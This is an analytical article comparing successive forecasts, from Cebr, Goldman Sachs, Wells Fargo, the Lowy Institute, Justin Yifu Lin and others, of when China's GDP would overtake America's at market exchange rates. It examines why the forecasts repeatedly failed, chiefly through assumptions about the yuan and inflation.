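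Cebr's new forecast put China's GDP at $45.5 trillion and America's at $44.9 trillion in 2037, a year after China was expected to overtake America, according to loveMONEY's *Future powerhouse economies*. A slightly weaker yuan would erase that lead of just over 1%. Cebr also thought there was a good chance that, if China attacked Taiwan, sanctions would prevent it from ever overtaking America. It estimated that exports to countries that would probably retaliate made up 15% of China's GDP.

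In July 2023 Cebr asked what would happen after 2036. Cebr's *We forecast that China will be the world's largest economy* (2023) had China in first place for only 21 years, with America retaking the lead in 2057 and India passing America in 2081. The result follows mostly from population. Cebr assumed that Chinese GDP per head would eventually grow by 2% a year and American GDP per head by 1%. But it expected China's population to fall from 1.2 billion in the mid-2050s to 590 million in 2100, or about 1.6% a year, while America's grew by about 0.3% a year. That gives

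- China: 2% − 1.6% ≈ 0.4% a year
- United States: 1% + 0.3% ≈ 1.3% a year

If America's economy grows 0.9 points a year faster than China's for the 43 years from 2057, it will be roughly 45 to 50% larger than China's by 2100, in line with Cebr's figure of 45%.

Cebr admitted that small, plausible changes in its assumptions would alter the results substantially. Its assumption about American growth already looks low. Since 2021, real American GDP has grown by about 2.5% a year and the population by less than 1%, so GDP per head has risen by more than 1.5% a year. If that continued, China's period in first place would be shorter or might not happen.

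The December 2023 edition delayed the date by only one year, to 2037, although the ratio of China's GDP to America's had fallen again. If it had kept the 2.6% yearly growth in the ratio that the previous edition implied, the date would have been around 2039. According to the Georgian business site Commersant, Cebr projected a 2038 GDP of $48.8 trillion for China and $47.8 trillion for America, and still expected America to regain first place in the 2050s.

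Cebr dropped that forecast a year later. In the December 2024 edition of its *World Economic League Table*, China does not overtake America within the 15 years covered, which Cebr blamed on the property sector and weak domestic demand. Cebr projected a 2039 GDP of $53.5 trillion for America and $44.8 trillion for China, according to loveMONEY's *The economic superpowers of the future, revealed*. The Chinese figure was $4 trillion lower than the one Cebr had published for 2038 a year before, and the American figure was $5.6 trillion higher. China's projected GDP at the end of the 2030s had fallen from 102% of America's to 84%. If the new path continued at the same pace, China would overtake America around 2050.

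In December 2025 the latest edition of Cebr's *World Economic League Table* brought the date forward again, to 2045. Cebr attributed the change mainly to a weaker long-term outlook for America, and saw no material structural improvement in China. Nina Skero, Cebr's chief executive, said the AI boom had propelled the American economy but warned that the government's debt was on an unsustainable path and could set off a painful correction in financial markets. The full ranking stops at 2040, with America first and China second in every year shown, so it doesn't cover the last five years before the predicted crossing.

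The 2045 date requires the ratio of China's GDP to America's to rise by 2.3% a year, while the IMF projects a rise of 1.6% a year to 2031. Cebr is due to publish its next edition in late December 2026. If that edition assumes the same 2.3% pace and starts from this year's ratio of 66%, its date will be about a year earlier.

### The Japan Center, Wells Fargo and Bloomberg Economics

The Japan Center for Economic Research, a think tank in Tokyo, revised its forecast faster than Cebr did. In December 2020 it expected China to overtake America in 2029 or slightly earlier. A year later it moved the date to 2033. In December 2022 it said that China was unlikely to overtake America in the next few decades.

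The center said China would find it difficult to overtake America even after 2036 because its labour force was shrinking, according to the quotes collected in Improve the News' *Will China's GDP Overtake the US, And If So When?*. A smaller workforce can explain why China may never overtake America, but it is a weak explanation for the timing of the revision, since demographers had expected the decline for years. The ratio of China's GDP to America's, however, fell abruptly in 2022, from 77% to 70%. The 2033 forecast implied that the ratio would grow by about 2.2% a year from 77%. At the same rate from 70%, China would overtake America in 2038. To drop the overtaking date altogether, the center must also have expected China's advantage in growth to shrink or disappear.

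Wells Fargo, an American bank, published its assumptions in enough detail for others to check them. In early 2022 its economists expected China to overtake America in 2032. Near the end of 2023, in a report republished by Action Forex, they moved the date to 2042 but still called the overtaking "inevitable". They attributed the delay mainly to deflation in China, where consumer prices had fallen by 0.5% in the year to November, and to a more resilient American economy. They also cited a weaker yuan, a short-lived rebound after China ended its zero-Covid policy, and worse geopolitical relations.

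They projected that in 2042 China's GDP would be 296 trillion yuan, or $57.5 trillion, and America's would be $56.5 trillion. That conversion implies an exchange rate of 5.15 yuan to the dollar, compared with about 7.1 when they wrote. At 7.1, China's GDP would be about $42 trillion, or 74% of America's.

The report's growth rates don't quite produce that total. Applied to China's 2022 GDP of about 120 trillion yuan, they give about 350 trillion yuan in 2042, which would be 87% of American GDP at 7.1 yuan to the dollar. With either total, China's GDP would overtake America's only if the yuan strengthened.

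Wells Fargo's economists expected the yuan to rise because most valuation methods showed it was undervalued. They thought China would gradually lift its capital controls, which limit the movement of money in and out of the country, and let the market set the exchange rate. But China had earlier tightened those controls to support the yuan, and if Chinese savers could move their money abroad freely, the currency might just as easily fall.

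Their short-term forecasts made the familiar mistake of underestimating real growth and overestimating inflation. They expected real growth of 4.5% in 2024 and 4.3% in 2025, but the official figure was 5.0% in both years. They expected consumer prices to rise by 1.5% and 1.8%, but prices barely rose. Nominal growth in yuan was about 4% a year, not the 6% they had assumed.

Bloomberg Economics, the news company's research arm, revised its forecast similarly in September 2023. Before the pandemic, it had expected China's GDP to pass America's around the early 2030s and stay ahead. It now expected China to take the lead in the mid-2040s, but only by a small margin, and then to fall behind again.

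## Forecasts that China would never take a lasting lead

Since at least 2014, some forecasters have doubted that China would take a lasting lead. Bloomberg Economics joined them in 2023, when it concluded that China would lead only briefly. The doubters mostly argued that China's real growth would slow because fast growth seldom lasts, its workforce would shrink, and its investment would earn less and less. Growth did slow, though by less than most of them projected. Yet the forecasts that can be checked against the ratio of the two countries' nominal GDPs still put China too high relative to America.

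### Regression to the mean

Lant Pritchett, a development economist, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, made the broadest case in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014). They argued that forecasters should expect any unusually fast-growing economy to slow towards the world average. Regression to the mean is the tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an extreme one, because part of what made the first result extreme was temporary. A baseball player on a hot streak, for example, will probably hit closer to his usual average in the next few games.

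They calculated the growth of GDP per head in up to 142 countries for each decade from 1950 to 2010, then checked whether the countries that grew fast in one decade also grew fast in the next. The link was weak, with a correlation of 0.24 to 0.36 between neighbouring decades and about zero between the 1970s and the 2000s. Growth in one decade explained at most 13% of the differences in countries' growth in the next.

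To turn this into a forecast, they fitted an equation to the data:

**future growth = a + b × past growth + c × ln(income per head)**

Setting b to 1 would extrapolate past growth in full and setting it to 0 would ignore it, but in the data b was about a third. China's GDP per head had grown by 9.7% a year in the 2000s, nearly eight points above the world average of 2%, and the equation carries about two and a half of those points into the forecast. After a small addition because China was poorer than the leaders, its predicted growth per head was 5.0% a year for 2013–23 and 3.3% for 2023–33. The typical error for a 20-year forecast was 1.6 points.

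Pritchett and Summers tested two objections to their forecast. The first was that very large countries might grow more steadily than small ones, but allowing for size lowered the growth forecast for the first decade to about 3%. The second was that booms might last longer than slumps. They do, but even the highest estimate put China's growth at only about 5%.

They also listed all 28 episodes since 1950 in which a country's GDP per head grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years, and the median growth rate afterwards was 2.1%. China's run, which began in 1977, had already lasted longer than any other. They thought that China's authoritarian government and its officials' wide discretion over business made a sudden stop more likely, though not inevitable. They considered rapid growth a much bigger risk than the middle-income trap. For a country with China's income but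 average growth, they put the chance of a sharp slowdown at 4.5%. That chance rose to 5.7% if income was $20,000 a head, and to 14.4% if the country instead grew as fast as China.

China's GDP per head then grew by about 5.7% a year from 2013 to 2023, with no sudden stop. The forecast was 0.7 percentage points too low, which was well within its margin of error and much closer than an extrapolation of the 2000s. The IMF's October 2013 projections were also close, though Pritchett and Summers had criticised them for assuming too much persistence in growth. The IMF expected growth per head of 6.5% a year in 2014–18, and the outcome was about 6.4%.

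The forecast for the second decade has been less accurate so far. GDP per head has grown by about 5% a year since 2023, so growth would have to slow to about 2.5% a year until 2033 for the decade's average to match the forecast of 3.3%.

The two economists, known for their pessimism about China's growth, slightly underestimated it, but their dollar figures implied too high a ratio of China's GDP to America's. They held exchange rates fixed and put China's GDP at $15.2 trillion in 2023, in 2013 dollars. If America's GDP had grown from its 2013 level of $16.7 trillion at 2% a year, the rate they assumed for the rest of the world, China's would have been about 75% of it. The actual ratio was 66%.

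### The Lowy Institute's building blocks

In March 2022 the economists Roland Rajah and Alyssa Leng wrote in the Lowy Institute's *Revising down the rise of China* that arguments from averages were unsatisfying because they often fail to explain why China had grown so fast for so long. They instead projected each source of growth separately.

Labour was the most predictable. They expected China's workforce to shrink by 0.8% a year for three decades. South Korea's and Taiwan's workforces grew by 1.5% a year when they were at China's stage of development, so China's workforce growth would be more than two percentage points a year lower than theirs was.

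Capital was the largest source. Investment had produced about three-quarters of China's growth in the 2010s, and they did not think it could continue at 43% of GDP. Because fewer new city dwellers would need fewer new flats, they forecast that housing investment would fall from 14% of GDP to 4% by 2050. They also forecast that public investment would halve to 8% of GDP by 2030. They calculated that if China kept building at its old pace, it would have $120,000 of public capital per worker by 2040, about 50% more than most rich countries.

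They expected productivity, the remaining source of growth, to rise by 1% a year instead of the recent 1.3%, a slowdown similar to the one in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Together, these forecasts implied economic growth of roughly 3% by 2030, 2% by 2040 and 2.5% on average to 2050. For China's economy to grow by 5% a year until 2050, productivity would have to grow by 2.3% a year, a pace China last managed before the 2008 financial crisis.

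Even so, Rajah and Leng expected China to overtake America in about 2030 and to reach a peak lead of 15%. The data behind the Lowy Institute's chart contain 30 values for each projection, which fit the years 2021 to 2050. On that reading, China overtakes America in 2030, as in the text.

| Year | Baseline projection | If China grew by 5% a year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 74% | 74% | 77% |
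| 2023 | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| 2025 | 85% | 85% | 64% |
| 2026 | 88% | 89% | 66% |
| 2030 | 101% | 109% | |
| 2050 | 115% | 231% | |

The two projections differ by only one percentage point in 2026, so China's growth rate can explain almost none of the 22-point miss. Relative real growth alone would have raised the ratio of China's GDP to America's from 77% in 2021 to about 85% in 2026, close to Lowy's 88%. Prices and the exchange rate account for most of the miss.

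Rajah and Leng foresaw part of this risk. Their baseline assumed that the yuan would appreciate in real terms. They calculated that without any appreciation, China's GDP would reach only about 90% of America's in the early 2030s and might never overtake it. They did not consider a large real depreciation, which is what happened.

They expected China to grow 3.4–4.0% a year between 2020 and 2035, and so far it has grown faster. Growth averaged about 5.2% a year from 2020 to 2026, helped by the rebound of 2021, so it would have to slow to between 2% and 3% a year from 2027 for the forecast to be right. The OECD (2025) projected growth of 4.4% in 2026 and 4.3% in 2027.

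### Fewer workers

The demographer Yi Fuxian gives China's ageing even more weight. According to Fortune (2024), he predicts that China's growth will fall to 3% by 2028 and be slower than America's from 2031 to 2035. If the OECD's projection for 2027 is right, growth would have to fall by more than a percentage point in a single year to reach 3% by 2028.

Demography seldom changes growth that quickly. *Eyes on the prize* (Williams 2023) reports that China's population aged 16 to 59 fell by more than 60 million between 2011 and 2022. That decline, about 0.6% a year, took perhaps half a percentage point off annual growth, and the economy still grew by 6–7% in most years. The effect will probably build up over decades, because children not born now would not have joined the workforce until the 2040s.

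Capital Economics, a research firm in London, based its forecast on ageing and an argument about policy. *China's "sorpasso"* (an Italian word for overtaking) forecast that China would still have the second-largest economy at market exchange rates in 2050. The firm thought slower productivity growth and a shrinking workforce would most likely stop China from ever passing America, but that China might overtake around 2030 and then fall behind again. That second outcome is now very unlikely, because the ratio of China's GDP to America's would have to rise by about 11% a year to reach 100% in 2030.

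Capital Economics also saw limits to China's high-investment model, arguing that investing up to half of GDP is difficult at any time, and harder once a country already has a lot of capital for its level of development and the state allocates more of the money. Neil Shearing, the firm's chief economist, expected China's share of world output at PPP to peak at 20% in the mid-2020s and fall to 17% by 2040, according to BusinessDay. The share is now about 20%, but it has not started to fall. It rises whenever China grows faster than the world, and the OECD projects that in 2026 China will grow 4.4% and the world 2.9%.

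### The OECD's long-run model

Guillemette (2025), in *OECD global long-run economic scenarios*, modelled 139 countries to 2100. The model resembles Goldman's, with output depending on workers, capital and the efficiency of labour. Labour efficiency grows as follows:

**efficiency growth = 1% + convergence speed × ln(US efficiency ÷ own efficiency) + momentum − climate damage**

The 1% is technical progress, which every country shares. The convergence speed depends on the rule of law, openness to the world economy and stable inflation, and a country with average scores closes about 1.3% of its gap with America each year. Momentum is the part of recent growth not captured by the rest of the equation, and it halves about every six years. Projected employment comes from UN population forecasts, and investment adjusts so that the capital stock slowly approaches 3.4 years of output.

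Suppose a country has a third of America's labour efficiency and a convergence speed of 1.1%, the average for the large emerging economies. Once momentum has faded, catch-up adds 1.1% × ln(3), or 1.2 points, to the 1% a year at which America's efficiency grows, so the country's efficiency grows by 2.2% a year. In the long run capital grows in step with output, so output growth is efficiency growth plus employment growth. If employment shrinks by 0.8% a year, the rate Rajah and Leng used for China's workforce, output grows by 1.4%. America gets no catch-up growth, but if its employment grows by 0.5% a year, its output grows by 1.5%. A much poorer country can therefore grow more slowly than the leader even while its output per worker is catching up.

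Something like this happens to China in the OECD baseline, where its potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain without overheating, falls below America's between 2040 and 2045. The paper compares economies at PPP, and on that measure China stays the largest until India passes it in the mid-2060s. Hofman (2026) points out in *China as number 3?* that America catches up with China again in the 2070s.

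The forecasts look different at market exchange rates. Simon Cox, who had defended the 2018 date in the bet with Michael Pettis, described a chart of successive forecasts in a video discussion published by The Economist in May 2026. The older forecasts show China overtaking America and its lead continuing to grow. Goldman's 2022 forecast shows China overtaking America, after which the two economies stay roughly level for decades. The line based on the OECD's figures shows China drawing about level and then losing ground.

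How close China's GDP comes to America's in dollars depends on its price level as well as its growth. In the OECD's 2018 scenarios, China's economy is 77% larger than America's at PPP in 2040, according to Business Standard. With that lead, China's GDP would match America's in dollars if its price level were 56% of America's, compared with 48% now. With a smaller lead, China's prices would have to rise further relative to America's.

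Guillemette warned readers not to treat the scenarios as predictions. The scenarios hold each country's institutions and policies constant, apart from changes already in law. Revisions between editions often reflect new methods rather than new views about a country. For example, the convergence mechanism changed in 2025.

### Lin's case for catching up

Justin Yifu Lin, a Peking University economist and former chief economist of the World Bank, has been the best-known optimist, and long expected China to overtake America around 2030. He argues that China can still grow fast because a country far behind can adopt technology that others have already invented. *Why ageing China won't overtake the US economy as the world's biggest*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post opposing his view, sets out the comparison behind his argument. In 2018 China's GDP per head was about a sixth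 of America's, as Japan's had been in 1960, Taiwan's in 1978 and South Korea's in 1986. All three then grew by 7–8% a year for two decades.

In an April 2025 speech reported by Wenxuecity (2025), Lin estimated China's potential growth at more than 8% a year until 2035 and 6% from 2036 to 2049. He expected actual growth of 5–6% and then 3–4%. By 2049 China's GDP per head could be half of America's and its economy up to twice as large. The upper estimate assumes that China will still have four times as many people as America, although its population is already falling.

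Lin's critics are right that Japan, Taiwan and South Korea had growing workforces. Subtracting Lowy's handicap of 2.3 points from growth of 7–8% leaves about 5–6%, which is what Lin himself expects until 2035. China grew by about 4.9% a year from 2019 to 2025, just below that range. Lin was roughly right about growth, but his 2030 date has failed for the same reason as Lowy's.

He has since moved it twice. According to The Standard's *China still on track to become the largest economy by 2035*, he said at the Asian Financial Forum in Hong Kong that China could still overtake by 2035 because it was growing three percentage points faster than America. At that pace, China's GDP would take nearly 15 years to rise from about 65% of America's to 100%, so overtaking by 2035 also required a stronger yuan. In October 2025 he moved the date to 2045, according to Da Costa (2025), *China could overtake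 the U.S. as the world's largest economy by 2045*.

The 2045 date is more cautious. It is based on annual growth of 4.5% in China and 1.6% in America, according to The EurAsian Times (2026). At those rates, China's GDP would rise from 66% of America's in 2026 to match it in about 2041, without any real appreciation. But America has grown by about 2.5% a year since 2021, and at that pace the date would be 2047 or 2048. Lin expects weaker American growth. In Pekingnology's *Justin Yifu Lin warns U.S. AI bubble will burst in 5 years*, he predicts that an AI bubble may burst in the United States before the end of the decade, though this has not happened so far.

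### The bet with Niall Ferguson

At a debate in Seoul in 2019, Lin bet the historian Niall Ferguson that China's GDP would overtake America's within 20 years. Ferguson's column *China's Three-Body Problem* (Jewish World Review, 2019) gives the measure as GDP in current dollars and the stake as 20,000 yuan. *When will China overtake the U.S. as the world's largest economy?* (Chandler and McGregor, 2021) gives the stake as $3,000, about the same amount. Williams gives it as 200,000 yuan, probably by adding a zero.

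Ferguson once held a different view, telling a Harvard audience in December 2011 that China would have the largest economy in 2016, according to The Harvard Crimson (2011). The IMF's PPP tables showed the same date at the time, and the forecast proved correct at PPP.

By 2019 he thought China's periods of stability always ended in chaos, and that the protests in Hong Kong might be the start of the next one. In 2021, during the crisis at the property developer Evergrande, he stood by the bet. Chandler and McGregor noted that an overwhelming majority of economists still expected China to overtake America by the early 2030s. But they thought the Communist Party's tighter control of business would discourage innovation, and they would not have bet against Ferguson.

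Ferguson is now clearly ahead, though China has not fallen into chaos. For Lin to win, the ratio of China's GDP to America's must rise by about 3.2% a year until 2039, twice as fast as the IMF projects. At the IMF's pace it would reach 81% by then, and the yuan would have to gain a further 23% in real terms to close the gap. If Lin's own date of 2045 is right, he will lose the bet, which expires in 2039.

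### Is the yuan too cheap?

Lin's supporters can argue that the market exchange rate undervalues what China produces. DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* (2026) makes this argument in preferring PPP to market rates. That is a reason to measure GDP at PPP, but it does not imply that the yuan will rise.

A forecast has to make the stronger claim that the yuan is below its proper value and will recover. Goldman's projections are based on the theory that a country's price level should rise as it catches up. China's has fallen instead, from about 63% of America's in 2015 to 48% in 2026, even as its economy grew faster than America's.

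The theory implies that the yuan is heavily undervalued and due for a large rise, but the theory has been no use for forecasting over ten years. The data don't settle whether to expect that rise. China's weak demand and low interest rates could end, but the theory does not predict when. The IMF expects a real appreciation in 2026, but one too small to show whether the larger rise is coming.

### Claims that are still open

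Most of the doubters' predictions concern years that have not yet arrived, and the table shows when each one can be checked.

| Forecaster | Claim | Can be checked in | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Fuxian | China's growth falls to 3% | 2028 | About 4.5% |
| Lowy Institute | China's growth falls to about 3% | 2030 | About 4.5% |
| Pritchett and Summers | GDP per head grows by 3.3% a year from 2023 | 2033 | About 5% a year so far |
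| Ferguson | China does not overtake within 20 years | 2039 | Ratio of 66% |
| OECD | China's growth falls below America's | 2040–45 | 4.4% against 1.7% |
| Capital Economics | China is still second | 2050 | Second |

A forecast that China's GDP will never overtake America's can be proved wrong but never confirmed. People who follow the question closely have still become more confident in it. Cox had already answered "perhaps not" in *Will China's economy ever overtake America's in size?*, because China's population was peaking earlier than expected. In The Economist's May 2026 panel discussion, three of the four journalists said that China would never overtake. The fourth expected China to overtake and perhaps fall behind again, and credited the idea to Capital Economics, which had joked that this outcome would let everyone be right.

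The magazine's newsletter subscribers disagreed. In a poll, 74% expected China to overtake eventually, and the largest group chose the 2030s. Overtaking even at the end of that decade would require the same 3.2% a year as Lin's forecast.

The panel's reasons differed. One member cited China's ageing population and wasted investment, but thought America could lose its own lead if it became hostile to immigration and less dynamic. Another said Beijing now chooses to put technology and national strength ahead of maximum GDP growth. The host also leaned towards "never", but could imagine China overtaking if it got ahead in AI.

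## The errors that recur

No forecast has yet named the right year for China's GDP to overtake America's at market exchange rates. The forecasters in the table below together named nine dates up to 2026, and China's GDP was less than 80% of America's in each of those years. The table includes everyone who named a date or ruled one out. "Open" means that the latest date is still in the future.

| Forecaster | First date | Latest date | Revisions | Largest revision | Status in 2026 |
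|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2041 | 2035 | 5 | 9 years later | 2026 failed, 2035 open |
| The Economist | 2019 | 2021 | 2 | 3 years later | Passed and failed |
| Standard Chartered | 2020 | 2022 | 1 | 2 years later | Passed and failed |
| IHS | 2024 | 2024 | 0 | | Passed and failed |
| Cebr | 2028 | 2045 | 11 | At least 9 years later | 2025 failed, 2045 open |
| Nomura | 2030 | 2028 | 1 | 2 years earlier | 2026 variant failed, 2028 open |
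| Oxford Economics | 2030 | 2029 | 1 | 1 year earlier | Open |
| Japan Center for Economic Research | About 2029 | None | 2 | Date dropped | Withdrawn |
| Wells Fargo | 2032 | 2042 | 1 | 10 years later | Open |
| Bloomberg Economics | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s | 1 | Over 10 years later | Open |
| Lowy Institute | 2030 | 2030 | 0 | | Open, but Lowy has since doubted it |
| Justin Yifu Lin | 2030 | 2045 | 2 | 10 years later | Open |
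| Bert Hofman | 2035 | 2035 | 0 | | Open, depends on reforms |
| Niall Ferguson | 2016 | Not before 2039 | 1 | Over 20 years later | Open |
| Capital Economics | Never | Never | 0 | | Open |
| IMF tables (PPP) | 2016 | 2014 | 2 | 5 years earlier | Happened in 2016 |
| OECD (PPP) | 2016 | 2016 | 0 | | Happened in 2016 |
| Feenstra and co-authors (PPP) | 2014 | 2014 | 0 | | Happened in 2016 |
| Subramanian (index of dominance) | 2020 | 2020 | 0 | | Happened in 2020 |

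Goldman's five revisions include a 2035 date it used briefly between 2005 and 2007. Cebr made its largest revision in December 2024 but published no date. A year later, it said 2045 was earlier than it had previously expected, so the unpublished date must have been after 2045, at least nine years later than the 2037 forecast in the edition before December 2024.

These are the forecasts that newspapers reported and people still quote, so the sample probably overrepresents bold dates. An economist who thought in 2010 that China might catch up some time after 2040 made no headlines. Cebr's series is least affected because it comes out every year, and in 2023 Cebr published a chart showing how its predicted date had changed.

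But the optimism extended beyond the headlines. Ruan (2014), in *The money has gone East*, wrote that many people believed China would overtake America in nominal terms by 2025. A 2022 Wall Street Journal report, reposted by Greek City Times, said that until recently many economists had assumed it would happen by the end of the decade. Even Capital Economics, which doubted that it would ever happen, thought China's GDP would most likely be 87% of America's in 2030. To reach that level by then, the ratio would now have to rise by 7% a year.

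The nine failed dates cover the same few years, and most of them relied on the same assumption about the yuan, so they are not nine independent pieces of evidence.

### What forecasters got right

Most forecasts of China's real growth since 2010 were good. The table compares six of them with official figures.

| Forecast | Period | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
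| The Economist, 2010 | 2010–19 | 7.75% | 7.3% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2011 | 2010–19 | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Standard Chartered, 2013 | 2013–20 | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Pritchett and Summers, 2014 (per head) | 2013–23 | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Cebr, 2020 | 2021–25 | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Wells Fargo, 2023 | 2024–25 | 4.4% | 5.0% |

The six forecasts missed by about half a percentage point a year on average, but three were too high and three too low, so the errors almost cancel. Errors about inflation and the yuan since 2013 nearly all made China's economy look too large, which is why the predicted dates for overtaking America were wrong in the same direction.

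Two growth forecasts were far too low. In 2003, Goldman's economists did not foresee that China would grow more than 10% a year in the 2000s. Pettis expected growth of 3.5% or less in the 2010s, but it was twice that.

All of this relies on official data. The Brookings study that Bloomberg Opinion cited in 2019 found that China's economy was smaller and growing more slowly than reported, with official GDP about 16% too high. If Chinese statisticians understated inflation, they overstated real growth by the same amount, and some of the apparent error about inflation was an error about growth. The exchange rate does not depend on Chinese statistics, so the share of the forecast error due to the yuan would not change.

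### 1. Expecting the yuan to keep rising

The table shows how much each term in the growth of the ratio of China's GDP to America's contributed to two forecast misses. The first column shows how much later The Economist's predicted overtaking date of 2019 becomes when we replace one of its assumptions with the outcome for 2010–19. The second shows how many percentage points higher the ratio would have been in 2025 if the yuan had kept its 2021 value, if prices had risen by 2% a year, or if real growth had matched Cebr's forecast of December 2020.

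| Term | Delay to The Economist's date | Points lost from the 2025 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The yuan | 3.8 years | 7 |
| Chinese inflation | 1.2 years | 5 |
| US inflation | 0.1 years | 5 |
| US real growth | −0.1 years | 2 |
| China's real growth | 0.3 years | 1 |

Forecasters expected the yuan to keep rising against the dollar because it had risen recently and because, in theory, currencies rise as poor countries catch up. Cebr first predicted that China would overtake America in 2028, partly because of "the continuing rise of the RMB" (the yuan), according to the International Business Times. The yuan has instead lost about a seventh of its value against the dollar since 2013.

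The assumption survived its failures. The later dates from Goldman, Standard Chartered and Wells Fargo all still depended on real appreciation of the yuan.

The IMF assumes a constant real exchange rate, which removes the bias towards China but not the uncertainty, since the yuan can also fall in real terms.

### 2. Expecting more inflation in China than in America

The Economist and Standard Chartered both expected prices to rise faster in China than in America. In the 2010s they did, though the gap was smaller than The Economist had assumed. But between 2021 and 2025, American prices rose quickly while Chinese prices did not rise.

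Chinese inflation and the yuan both fell short of expectations, so forecasters who had counted on both higher inflation than America's and a rising yuan lost both parts of the expected gain in China's relative GDP. Errors about the two should partly cancel out, because a rising currency normally makes up for lower inflation.

### 3. Underestimating American growth

Cebr's December 2020 forecast of American growth was too low by about 0.8 percentage points a year. The extra growth took only about two points off the ratio of China's GDP to America's by 2025, but forecasters keep making the same error. Cebr in 2019 and Goldman in 2022 both expected America's unusual strength to fade, which it has not done so far. Cebr's latest edition is again more pessimistic about America than most other forecasts, which is the main reason it brought forward its date for China overtaking America to 2045.

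American inflation caused larger forecast errors than American growth did. Between 2021 and 2025, the two together lowered the ratio of China's GDP to America's by about as much as the yuan did. They rank below the yuan because forecasts of the American economy were nearly right in the 2010s, when the yuan was already causing errors.

The assumed American growth rate matters most when China's growth advantage is small. Bloomberg Opinion showed this in 2019 with three calculations based on real growth alone. With China growing at 8% from 2011 and America at 1.8%, China would overtake America in 2023. Starting from the 2019 data and lowering China's growth to 6% moved the date to 2028. When America's growth was raised to 2.2% and China's GDP and growth were reduced in line with the Brookings study, China did not catch up by 2050.

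### 4. Projecting the recent past

Forecasters moved the overtaking date closer after China had done well and further away after it had done badly. In 2007 Goldman raised the convergence speed it assumed to match a boom. Goldman published its earliest overtaking date shortly before The Moscow Times (2012) reported, in early 2012, that the BRIC economies were doing "better than anyone could have expected". Forecasters together brought their dates forward after the first year of the pandemic, then pushed them back in 2022 and 2023.

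Cebr's record fits this pattern only partly. It moved its forecast date four years later in 2015, after the yuan had weakened, five years earlier in 2020 and six years later in 2022. But twice it did the opposite of what simple extrapolation would suggest. In December 2021 it moved the date two years later, although the ratio of China's GDP to America's had risen by seven percentage points in a single year. In 2025 it moved the date earlier, although the ratio had fallen slightly.

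In the 1980s, the Yale economist William Nordhaus developed a formal test of whether forecasters use information well. He explained in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1985) that most studies of accuracy compare forecasts of different events, such as each year's inflation. He instead examined the revisions between successive forecasts of the same event.

Suppose a forecaster says in 2024 that China will overtake in 2035, and already expects to say 2037 a year later. The forecaster should say 2037 now. If each forecast includes everything the forecaster knows, only news can change it, and nobody can predict news. Earlier revisions are already known, so they should not help to predict the next one. In symbols, if rₜ is the revision in year t, then

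**average of (rₜ × rₜ₊₁) = 0**

A positive average means that forecasters tend to revise in the same direction twice because they adjust too slowly, while a negative average means that they overreact and then have to revise in the opposite direction.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had found that forecasters absorb news slowly, in a pattern that suggests they dislike large, sudden changes.

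Cebr's series is long enough to try the test by hand. The table uses the ten revisions from December 2014 to December 2023, measured in years, with a plus sign when the predicted date moved later. It omits the last two editions because Cebr did not publish a date in December 2024.

| Edition | Revision | Next revision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | −3 | +4 | −12 |
| December 2015 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
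| December 2016 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| December 2017 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| December 2018 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| December 2019 | +1 | −5 | −5 |
| December 2020 | −5 | +2 | −10 |
| December 2021 | +2 | +6 | +12 |
| December 2022 | +6 | +1 | +6 |
| Total | | | −5 |

Dividing the total by the sum of the squared revisions in the second column, which is 96, gives −0.05. On this estimate, a one-year revision is almost no help in predicting the next one. Adjusting for the average revision, which moved the date nearly a year later, changes the result to about −0.2. Cebr's forecasts therefore pass the test that most of the forecasters in Nordhaus's study failed.

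The result proves very little because, with only nine pairs, chance alone can easily produce a correlation anywhere between about −0.65 and +0.65. If the true correlation were 0.3, it would take more than forty revisions to tell it apart from zero, and Cebr would not have published that many until the 2050s.

The near-zero figure also combines two opposite tendencies. Cebr moved its date earlier twice in this period, in 2014 and 2020, and pushed it back the following year both times. After pushing the date back, it usually pushed it back again or left it alone the next year. Cebr seems to have overreacted to good news about China and adjusted slowly to bad news, but two cases of good news are too few to be sure. Goldman's revisions look more like the ones Nordhaus described. It moved its date earlier four times in a row, then pushed it back nine years in one revision.

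Including the last two editions, Cebr moved its date for China's GDP overtaking America's later eight times and earlier three times. This may look like a steady drift towards later dates, but it could be luck, since eleven coin tosses give eight or more heads about 11% of the time.

Predicted overtaking dates would tend to move later even if forecasters made no mistakes, because lower growth delays the date by more than higher growth brings it forward. In 2026, a forecaster who expects China to gain 3% a year on America would name 2040. If new evidence is equally likely to change that rate to 2% or 4%, the date becomes either 2047 or 2037, which average to 2042, two years later than the original forecast. Repeated postponement is therefore not enough to show that a forecaster ignored information.

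### 5. Naming one year without a range

In December 2014 Cebr estimated Britain's GDP that year at $2,828 billion and France's at $2,827 billion, and sensibly added that the gap was "well within the margin of error". But the same release forecast that China would overtake America in 2025, eleven years away, without giving a margin of error.

The projected leads are often so small that a tiny error would erase them. In the December 2023 edition, as Commersant reported, China's lead in 2038 is only about 2%. An error of 0.14 percentage points a year in relative growth over the 15 years would eliminate that lead, and no forecaster in the master table has been that accurate.

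In July 2023 Cebr also named single years for much more distant events, 2057 for America regaining first place and 2081 for India passing America. Over only twelve years, its forecasts of when China would overtake America have varied between 2025 and 2045, which suggests how wide a range it should have given.

Giving a single date without a range ranks low among these errors because it doesn't make a forecast wrong. A range around 2019 would have shown readers how unsure The Economist was, but it could still have been wrong if it had relied on the same yuan assumption.

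### 6. Mixing PPP and nominal figures

In 2013 The Week's *China's economy won't overtake America's anytime soon* cited an IMF forecast that China would overtake America in 2016 and a Chinese Academy of Sciences forecast that it would do so in 2019. It then noted that America's GDP was still roughly twice China's. But the IMF's forecast was for GDP at purchasing power parity, while the size comparison used nominal GDP. To catch up by 2016, China's nominal GDP would have had to gain about 26% a year on America's. The article did not say which measure the Academy had used.

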